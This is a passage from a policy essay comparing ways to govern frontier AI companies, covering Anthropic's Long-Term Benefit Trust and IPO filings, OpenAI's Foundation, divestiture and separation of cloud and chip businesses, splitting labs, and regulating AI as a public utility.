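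The trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

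The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. Frazier has seen no explicit requirement that managers go to the board with a decision about releasing a dangerous model. A trustee might therefore learn of a release too late to do anything except replace directors.

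#### The clause that lets stockholders change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that nobody could assess this clause without knowing the percentages. Even if investors never used it, the threat could discourage trustees from doing anything investors disliked.

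One reader replied that "powerless" was an overstatement, because a power with limits is still a power and a simple majority could not override the trust. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, which matters because a trust that 60% of stockholders can abolish is much weaker than one that only 95% can abolish. The pre-listing charter contained no override, so loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which was not public. As late as 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

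#### What the listing documents add

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), published four days later, calls the structure "novel" and describes the trust as independent, with "financially disinterested" trustees. It also provides for Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders, which carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights. Mowshowitz concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees, whom the trust is meant to restrain, can overrule it if they act together.

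The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the company does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Once the founders' Class F share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board.

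Investors without votes can still put pressure on the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Directors who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider whether the delay might cost Anthropic that money.

### The OpenAI Foundation

#### The failed removal of Sam Altman

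OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many also expected to profit from a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

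The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that safety was one of them, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could stop a particular dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to do that. It is much better evidence that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough if the staff can leave together.

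The directors might have won with a better explanation or more preparation. In the comments on the early critique of Anthropic's trust, one commenter recalls that prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50%. Another replies that traders may not have known how strong Microsoft's position was. The reply is fair, because traders' uncertainty doesn't show that the board had a real chance.

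#### The attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to release its business from the nonprofit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, to intervene. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The two attorneys general allowed the rest of the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, on several conditions.

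The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The company must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

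The conditions allow a public official to go to court if the company breaks its promises, a safeguard that Anthropic's trust lacks. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two bank chief executives OpenAI recruited in July 2026 joined both boards. To restrain the company, these directors would have to overrule themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

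Two directors are better placed to object because they sit only on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the other board's meetings as a non-voting observer. But under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and intervene before the release.

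Investors cannot yet check how OpenAI would describe these arrangements in a prospectus, because it has not published one.

### Fried's comparison

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter compare the two companies in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They worry that "mission guardians" who can override investors may harm both the investors and the mission. Gioino reports that they know of only three companies that have tried this: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

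When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several American states sold Unilever investments in response, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he stayed.

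Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors can end the trust, so the trustees must avoid anything investors would find intolerable. The trust also picks only a majority of the board, and some decisions need more than a simple majority of directors. He considers OpenAI's directors no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and suspects the company may ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions if these make it hard to go public.

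Three companies are a small sample, and Unilever's shares faced other problems in that period, including a failed bid for another company's consumer health business. Fried also judges the designs partly by the risk to investors. Someone worried about concentrated power could reach the opposite conclusion, because a trust that investors can abolish will struggle to stop a release they badly want.

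His comparison also predates Anthropic's prospectus, which changes who is likely to use the override. Suppose, for illustration, that the override required two-thirds of the general vote. The founders' Class F shares would carry 50.1% of that vote, so the founders would need only about a third of the Class A votes to reach the threshold. Public investors could never reach it without the founders, so the trustees would have to worry more about the founders and less about public investors.

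### A compulsory version

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a compulsory voting trust for AI firms. Sanders's commission would vote shares that the public owned, while Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation depend on structures those companies adopted themselves. Companies can abandon voluntary commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 without announcing the change, and its lawyers continued to describe the company as a benefit corporation in court.

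A law would first have to identify the votes to move. At Meta and Alphabet, it could cover the founders' ten-vote shares. These normally convert to one-vote shares when the founder transfers them, so the law would have to block the conversion. Otherwise the trustees in the worked example would receive 14% of the votes instead of 62%, and the other shareholders would gain control. At Anthropic, the obvious target is the Class F share. OpenAI has no controlling founder, so a law would have to change who chooses the Foundation's directors.

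#### Who would choose the trustees

If the president chose the trustees, the trust would have the main political weakness of a public stake without providing its dividends. If the company chose them, it could pick people who rarely disagreed with it. Trustees who elect their own successors are independent of both, but they might answer to nobody, which is Fried's complaint about the Ben & Jerry's directors.

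A possible compromise, based on the defence model, is to let the company nominate people with no ties to it and let a public agency reject them. A law could divide the approvals between, say, a federal court and several state attorneys general, and give trustees long, non-renewable terms, so that one administration could not fill every place. A court could remove a trustee for misconduct or a conflict of interest. The court would be less useful against an honest trustee with poor judgment, because judges are reluctant to second-guess business decisions.

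Each firm should probably have its own trustees. A single body that controlled the votes at every frontier lab would be more powerful than any founder is now, and it could coordinate prices as well as safety. Separate trustees would find it harder to agree on a slowdown, but anyone plotting to seize power would have to win over several groups of them.

#### Whether they could resist staff and investors

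Researchers can still leave a lab after a law transfers its votes to trustees. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had an offer from Microsoft, which OpenAI's board did not control. If every large American lab had trustees with similar duties, staff would find it harder to escape such oversight by moving to a rival. They could still go abroad or found a start-up, and some would probably have the money to do so.

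Investors have less leverage over a company that does not need their money soon. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, which would let its trustees withstand a dispute for some time. OpenAI is still trying to raise money, so its investors could refuse to provide it. TWA's trustees never faced this problem because the company's lenders had appointed them.

Trustees would have a better chance if they acted before a crisis. They could insist on directors with relevant expertise, commission their own tests of unreleased models and agree in advance on what would justify delaying a release. Employees might still object to a delay, but they would be less likely to see it as a sudden attack on their company. OpenAI's directors had made no such preparations when they dismissed Altman, and they gave the staff little reason to take their side.

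## The case for divestiture and separation

Trustees who took over a founder's votes would still control everything the company owned. At Google that includes AI chips, a cloud business, the Gemini models and the search engine that uses them. Divestiture would make the company smaller, so whoever held the votes would control less. Its advocates usually combine it with structural separation, a rule that bars a company from owning businesses at two specified levels of an industry. Without such a rule, a company that had to sell its AI lab could start another.

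### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A cloud company that develops its own AI, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do, can hold back a rival lab without refusing to serve it. It can give its own models the newest chips first, offer the rival worse terms or fix the rival's technical problems more slowly. It also sees how much computing power the rival uses, and may be able to guess from that what the rival is planning.

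A rule against discrimination would forbid a cloud company from making a rival AI developer wait longer for chips, but a regulator would have to prove that the developer waited longer because it was a rival, and not because chips were scarce. The cloud company knows far more about its own queues than any regulator does, and it gains from every delay it can blame on scarcity. Separation removes the motive to delay rivals, because a cloud company with no models of its own earns most by selling to whoever pays.

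In *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, proposes taking cloud computing away from the largest platforms and then regulating it as a utility. In *AI and Market Concentration*, von Thun, Radsch and Nie also call for divestitures, and for fair access to the cloud so that its owners cannot favour their own services. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* combines separation with "bright-line" rules that ban such favouritism in advance. Both institutes therefore want separation as well as conduct rules, not instead of them.

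Google's dealings with Anthropic are evidence against the fear that cloud companies will withhold computing power from their rivals. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, even though Gemini competes with Claude. But Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it profits if Claude succeeds. It might treat a start-up in which it has no stake less well.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, contains some evidence about start-ups' access to AI chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. Separation would not solve this problem, because an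 independent cloud company would also prefer large customers.

### The cloud-and-investment loop

When a cloud company invests in an AI lab, much of the money may return to it as payment for computing power. Suppose it buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends $8 billion of that on the company's cloud service. If the service costs $5 billion to provide, the company records $8 billion in sales and $3 billion in profit. It has then spent a net $7 billion on the shares, so if the lab fails it loses $7 billion instead of $10 billion, and it still has servers it can rent to someone else.

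The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". They studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the FTC had ordered the five companies to hand over. One cloud company expected to recover its spending on equipment even if its partner ran out of money.

The partnerships also gave the cloud companies information and influence. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own models could compete. At least one lab could not release a new model on its own before offering it through its partner's cloud.

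The FTC redacted most of the details that would show which company did what, and its staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). The documents end in September 2024, and the commitments have grown much larger since then.

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment, January 2025 | Lab's reported cloud commitment, January 2025 | Lab's cloud commitment, November 2026 |
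|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

The OpenAI figure for 2026 comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which tracks computing contracts. It counts about $300 billion that OpenAI has promised to another supplier, Oracle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, which brings its minimum payments to the three big cloud companies to $276.2 billion. So each lab is less dependent on a single cloud company than the FTC's documents suggest, but both have committed far more money to cloud companies as a group.

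The loop has also become less circular, because most of the money that Anthropic will pay Amazon has to come from customers and other investors. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026), less than a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), and its public offering in November raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

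Anthropic's commitment does not account for most of Amazon's cloud sales either. It averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of the $184 billion in annualized sales that Amazon (2026) reported for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). But the commitment is a minimum, and OpenAI is also a large customer.

The shares have had a bigger effect on reported profits. When a lab's valuation rises, an investor can record the increase as income without receiving any cash. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic and Alphabet recorded similar gains of about $28.7 billion, according to Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's net income fell by 2.4% even though AWS's operating income rose by 55%. The main reason was that the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5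 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

Sharma, an economist, argues that these links could turn one lab's failure into a wider crisis, because its investors would lose their investment and a major customer at the same time. He wants antitrust authorities to make the companies sell their stakes. That would spare a cloud company the loss on its shares in the lab, but the company would still have built data centres for a customer that could no longer pay.

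### Where to make the cut

The AI Now Institute lists several possible separations, some involving power companies. Senator Sanders's bill would also separate AI companies from other businesses, though mainly so that the public fund could take half of each AI company.

#### Cloud computing from model development

Google, Microsoft and Amazon could sell either their AI labs or their data centres. Either sale would work, but a general order to spin off the cloud business might not. If AWS took Amazon's models with it, it would still compete with its customers.

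Separating cloud companies from their model development businesses would remove their reason to favour their own models. But the cloud market would remain as concentrated as it is now, and the largest companies could still charge high prices. The separation also wouldn't reduce the power of the founders of independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main difficulty with separation is funding. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter, and that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion this year, largely on AI data centres. AWS could probably survive alone, since it earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter. Google's lab would be more exposed because it would lose the support of the advertising business and have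 to raise money from investors, as OpenAI is now struggling to do. It might then turn to a cloud company, so a rule that separated the businesses would also have to limit shareholdings.

Separate companies can do some joint design of chips and models by contract, which partly answers Google's likely objection that it designs the two together. Anthropic helps Amazon develop chips, and a participant in one partnership the FTC studied estimated that joint design had given the cloud company more performance for its money.

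#### Chip designers from AI investments

Nvidia would have to sell its shares in OpenAI and its smaller holding in Anthropic. This would be fairly easy because no business would need reorganising. The sale would remove one reason for Nvidia to send scarce chips to labs it partly owns.

But Nvidia's power comes mainly from its chips, so it would still dominate the market for AI processors and decide which customers to supply first. The rule might have a larger effect on Amazon and Google, which are not usually thought of as chip designers. Both design AI chips, so a rule that covered every designer would force them to sell their shares in Anthropic.

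#### Model developers from applications

Under separation, OpenAI would sell ChatGPT, and Anthropic would sell its Claude app and its programming tool, Claude Code. Each would keep its models and sell access to them. A company that builds a programming tool on Claude would no longer compete with its own supplier. Today, Anthropic can see which products succeed and offer its own version at a lower price. The model developers would also lose direct contact with hundreds of millions of users, but would still decide how their models are trained to answer.

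A regulator would find it hard to say where a model ends and an application begins. A chatbot is a fairly thin layer of software around a model, and developers keep training models to do things that once needed a separate program, such as searching the web or running code. The regulator would have to redraw the line with every generation of models. Separating the two businesses would also do nothing about a developer's unreleased models, which matter most to people who worry about coups.

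#### Cloud companies' shares in labs

Amazon and Google would have to give up their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft its shares in OpenAI. Together these shares are worth more than $500 billion, so selling them all quickly would push their prices down. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could avoid that by distributing the shares to their own shareholders instead.

Divestiture aims to make each company compete fully, because a company has less reason to compete with a rival whose profits it shares. Internal emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly for defensive reasons. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that his worst case was OpenAI leaving the company's cloud for Amazon's and then sharing a big innovation with a competitor. Sharma thinks this is consistent with the 2023 merger guidelines on minority stakes.

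The sale would not put anyone new in charge of Anthropic. Anthropic says its Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when a business partner sells them to an unconnected buyer. But the founders' special share would still outvote all Class A holders combined.

The contracts would also survive a sale of shares. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but selling shares would not be a breach. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and receives part of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. The Open Markets Institute wants to reverse the partnerships as well as the investments. Cancelling every contract would leave the labs short of computing power, so a narrower order removing exclusivity and technology-sharing clauses would probably do more good.

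### Splitting one lab into two

None of these measures would reduce a leading lab's power over its own models. A court or legislature could do that by dividing the lab itself. In one respect this is easier than dividing a railway, because each successor can have a complete copy of the file that holds a model's weights. Customers could then choose between two suppliers of the same model from the first day.

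The copies would lose value as newer models appeared, so each successor would also need computing capacity to train new models, and that capacity has to be divided. Customers can be divided along with the chips that serve them, but dividing the chips used for training would make each successor's training runs smaller. If the computing power used to train leading models quadruples every year, it doubles every six months. A successor that started with half the chips and grew at the same rate as the undivided lab would therefore reach any given size of training run about six months later. The successors would also duplicate some experiments.

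Staff are harder to divide than chips. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. If such a group went to one successor company, the other would have the old model without the people who knew how to improve it. A court that assigned employment contracts still could not make researchers stay. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly employees can threaten to leave en masse.

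Splitting Anthropic would also mean dividing its purchase commitments and leases, which Rijo reports come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The suppliers agreed to these terms with one large company and might not accept two smaller ones. If both successors remained liable for the whole amount, the failure of one could cause the other to fail. If one received too little capacity, it would have to rent more at short notice, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million.

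An order meant to reduce a controlling founder's power would also have to divide ownership, by making the founder choose between the two labs. An ordinary spin-off would leave the founder in charge of both.

Even a successful split might not change the market much. On the OpenRouter figures, dividing the largest model provider, with 19% of use, into two equal firms would lower the HHI by about 180 points, from 1,150 to 970. The benefit would be much greater if one lab had models that nobody else could match, because splitting it would give its customers two suppliers instead of one.

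Part of this benefit doesn't require a split. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that the leading developer might have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as extra computing power. If computing power quadrupled each year and algorithms stayed the same, those models would be about 20 months behind. Better algorithms would shorten the gap. The leader would keep its staff, its data centres and a limited lead.

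### Whether more labs would be more dangerous

Breaking up a leading AI lab could intensify the race between labs. A lab that is six months ahead can use some of that time for safety tests and still release its model first. If a court split it in two, each half would have an equally advanced rival and no lead to use for testing. Any agreement to slow down would also require one more company to sign and be monitored.

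Each additional lab gives thieves another place from which they could steal a model. If each lab independently has a probability *p* of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among *n* labs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, this is 14% for three labs and 26% for six. One theft might be enough, because thieves can copy a model as easily as its owner can. The same reasoning applies to insiders who might misuse a model, and to accidents, since every lab makes its own attempt to build a dangerous technology safely.

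Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, takes this reasoning furthest in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models in a joint public-private project, at facilities with extensive security. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than leaving the work to large technology companies. When he wrote, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

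The objection is strong against splitting a lab but weak against most other kinds of separation. If Google sold its lab, or Amazon sold its shares in Anthropic, the number of frontier labs would stay the same. Rivalry might become a little fiercer if Amazon sold, because it now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic and has some reason to keep either from ruining the other.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that having a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than several, would concentrate power to an extreme degree. AGI is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. A single project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so insiders could more easily give a model secret loyalties. The project could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would be selling something similar. And it would probably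 work so closely with the US government that neither could act as a check on the other. Another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, considers whether the first successful project might become a world government in practice if AI progress accelerated enough.

A single project could include safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt these would last. A company with competitors must sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly shares its models only as long as the politicians who control it insist.

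They also question the safety benefits of a single Western project. Regulation could limit racing between several labs, and competition sometimes encourages safety, for instance when companies look for faults in each other's models. A single project might provoke China to combine its own efforts and try harder to steal the result. The project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security, but it would be a more attractive target.

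Their best guess, though they are very unsure, is that a single project would do more harm than good. They think this partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could agree with everything they say about power and still prefer one project.

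Their argument supports keeping existing labs apart more strongly than it supports creating new ones. The first independent rival can expose wrongdoing, offer customers an alternative and sell the government a second model. A sixth rival adds little to what the other five already provide, but it is one more target for thieves. A merger between the two leading labs would therefore be more worrying than leaving them both whole. That would change if one lab pulled so far ahead that the others could no longer check its work or offer a substitute. Splitting that lab, or making it sell the weights of its older models, would then give it a rival again.

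## The case for treating AI as a public utility

Breaking up a company gives its customers a choice only if the market can support more than one supplier. Where it cannot, governments have often let one company keep its monopoly but regulated its prices and treatment of customers. Most Americans get their electricity this way. Some writers want similar rules for AI because a few companies control the chips and data centres. Others are more worried about dangerous models and lost jobs, as in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*.

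### What utility regulation consists of

Roman and medieval innkeepers had to accept any traveller who was not unruly. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a guide from the nonprofit Regulatory Assistance Project, describes this as one of the earliest forms of business regulation. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois limit what grain warehouses charged, because their business affected the whole community. States applied the same principle to railways and, from about 1900, to electricity companies.

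An electricity company needs a licence to operate, which often makes it the only supplier in its area. In return, it must serve everyone there who can pay, and it may not favour one customer over another in the same position. A public commission approves its prices and supervises its budgets and building plans. Other rules may limit what else the company owns, so that its electricity customers do not pay for a risky venture.

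Utilities also get privileges, including limited liability for negligence and the power to take private land (Hempling, *The Traditional Utility Monopoly*). AI companies would probably welcome limited liability, but it would give them less reason to prevent accidents.

### How a commission sets prices

A commission usually works out how much revenue the company needs and divides it by expected sales. In simplified form,

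*R* = *C* + *rB*,

where *R* is the allowed revenue, *C* is the year's operating costs, including depreciation and taxes, *r* is the permitted rate of return and *B* is the capital invested in equipment now in use, after depreciation. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide from the association of state utility commissioners, lists depreciation and taxes separately but gives the same total.

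Suppose a regulated company that rents out AI chips has $20 billion invested and a permitted return of 8%, or $1.6 billion a year. Each year it spends $2.4 billion on electricity, staff and taxes, and its equipment loses $4 billion in value. Its allowed revenue is the sum of these three amounts, $8 billion. If it expects to sell four billion hours of chip time that year, it may charge $2 an hour.

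#### Why the formula rewards building too much

If the commission allows an 8% return and investors would have accepted 6%, the company earns an extra 2% on every dollar it invests. Suppose it needs more capacity and can either buy $1 billion of chips or pay engineers $100 million a year to make its software more efficient. In the first year, the chips would cost customers $280 million ($200 million of depreciation and an $80 million return), while the engineers would cost them $100 million. But the company would make $20 million more than its investors require by buying the chips, and nothing extra by hiring the engineers, because the commission lets it recover operating costs without a profit.

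The economists Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, put this incentive into a formal model. If *c* is what capital really costs the company, an unregulated firm keeps investing until another dollar of capital brings in just *c* a year. In their model, a regulated firm keeps going until it brings in only

*c* − *λ*(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *λ*),

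where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how tightly the limit on profits binds. Whenever *r* is greater than *c*, this is less than *c*, so the firm behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is. Averch and Johnson also found that such a firm may expand into other regulated markets at a loss and drive out rivals with lower costs. That is one reason to restrict a utility's other businesses.

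*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) tested the theory on four decades of price decisions for large American electricity and gas companies. They estimate that commissions have allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points higher than their capital required, depending on the method of calculation. The 2026 version of the study finds that one extra point of return goes with 2% to 4% more capital. Customers paid about $7 billion a year too much, mostly because the returns were too generous and only slightly because companies overbuilt.

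The companies contributed to this by asking for new prices quickly when their cost of capital rose and delaying the next rate case when it fell. Commissions, which often have few financial experts, tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars.

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, blames the utility model for wasteful building and higher bills while AI companies need enormous amounts of new energy infrastructure. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) proposes setting a utility's allowed rate of return equal to its cost of capital, which would remove the incentive to overbuild if commissions could measure that cost accurately. Commissions can also fix prices for several years, so that the utility keeps some of what it saves, or tie its revenue to targets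 such as reliability.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal

The most detailed plan for applying utility law to AI is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and ask which rules would suit each.

Under the proposed equal-access rules, chip designers and manufacturers would have to treat customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would have to serve every customer at uniform, published prices. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, might have to give all application developers access on similar terms. A regulator might also need to set some prices, because a company could otherwise comply with the rules by charging everyone more than they could afford.

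Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separating the cloud business from the businesses that depend on it over equal-access rules, because favouritism is hard to prove and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. But they see equal-access rules as a useful addition to separation as well as a substitute for it, since a separate cloud company could still overcharge or turn customers away.

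Other rules would make it easier to switch suppliers. American telephone companies must let customers take their numbers with them. Rules for AI developers could similarly require a common interface, so that a company using an OpenAI model could try Google's without rewriting its software. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that rules could require competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own computers. This would reduce the advantage of having the most users, but it would also leave fewer independent models, and a fault in the shared one would affect everyone using it.

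Critics object that AI changes too fast to regulate. Supporters of treating it as a public utility reply that the models change but the structure of the industry is fairly stable. This is more convincing for chips and data centres than for models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American labs, Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* described the model layer as more competitive than the layers beneath it. Telecommunications law shows the risk of drawing legal boundaries around technologies. According to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, American law regulated telephones, broadcasting and cable separately until digital networks could carry all three. A law that treats models and applications as separate industries could become outdated in the same way.

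### Which parts of AI resemble a utility

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If every supplier must spend a fixed amount *F* to enter the market and *m* for each unit it sells, one company can supply *Q* units for *F* + *mQ*, while two would spend 2*F* + *mQ* between them. For example, two electricity companies serving the same street would each have to run their own wires.

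Training a model is also a large fixed cost, so a frontier model might seem to qualify. But on this definition nearly all software would qualify too, as McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, points out. Video games are expensive to write and cheap to copy, yet thousands compete because players want different games. He would therefore regulate something as a natural monopoly only if it passed five tests:

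1. Costs keep falling, or the product keeps becoming more useful, as one supplier serves more of the market.
2. Competing versions would be much the same.
3. The company can separate it from its other activities without losing too much efficiency.
4. It has looked like a monopoly for long enough to rule out a temporary lead.
5. Regulation would serve an important social purpose beyond slightly lower prices.

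McNish would apply these tests to particular assets instead of whole companies. He thinks Google's index of web pages might pass, but its search engine probably would not. The table applies the first two tests to AI.

| Part of the industry | Is one supplier cheapest? | Are competing versions much the same? | What a commission could regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | Probably | ASML has no competitor | Prices and waiting times, if the Dutch government agreed |
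| AI processors | Design costs favour large companies | Partly, but software ties many customers to Nvidia | The allocation of scarce chips |
| Cloud computing | Probably not; several companies are already huge | Largely, for standard chips | The price of an hour's use and the waiting time |
| Frontier models | On cost alone, yes | For everyday tasks, but less so for hard ones | The price per token and access to new models |
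| Applications | Rarely | No | Little |

ASML comes closest to a natural monopoly, but the United States cannot regulate its prices alone. *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (Bryson, 2026) argues that the new utilities operate across borders and that countries need treaties to regulate them. Bryson does not mean a global treaty, because that would give too many countries a veto.

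Cloud computing is the most practical target for utility regulation, even though it is not a natural monopoly. An hour on a standard chip is easy to define, and a commission could compare how long a cloud company's own lab and a rival lab waited for the same chips. *Electricity Regulation in the US* explains that American states can regulate a business of sufficient public importance even if it is not a monopoly, so the commission would not have to prove that the company was one.

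Frontier models are the hardest to price. A commission could set a maximum price per million tokens, but a developer could then make the model's answers longer or quietly substitute a weaker model. If the commission also regulated quality, it would have to decide how much better each new model was. In price cases, regulators often look three to five years ahead, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

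The price formula could also make the race between labs worse. If a commission counted training costs as invested capital and allowed a return above the cost of capital, *c*, a lab would earn more by training larger models, whether or not customers needed them. A fixed price would avoid this problem but give the lab a reason to cut costs that customers could not see, including safety testing.

### What price control leaves out

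A fair price doesn't make a model safe. A criminal can misuse a cheap model as easily as an expensive one, and a commission that checks invoices will not discover that a model has a secret loyalty to its developer. Electricity commissions are a weak precedent here, because other government agencies usually deal with the damage that power companies do to air, water and land.

A duty to serve could increase the danger. A developer might want to offer a model that is good at breaking into computers only to vetted security researchers, but a strict equal-access rule would require it to sell access to anyone who could pay. The old rule for innkeepers, which let them turn away unruly guests, suggests a compromise. AI companies could likewise refuse dangerous customers on published grounds that applied equally to competitors.

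Licensing could reduce the danger more than price controls could. A commission that approves power stations before construction could, in principle, approve training runs the same way, and it could demand the company's internal records. But it would need experts in dangerous capabilities as well as accountants, and it would be enforcing a safety law under the name of utility regulation.

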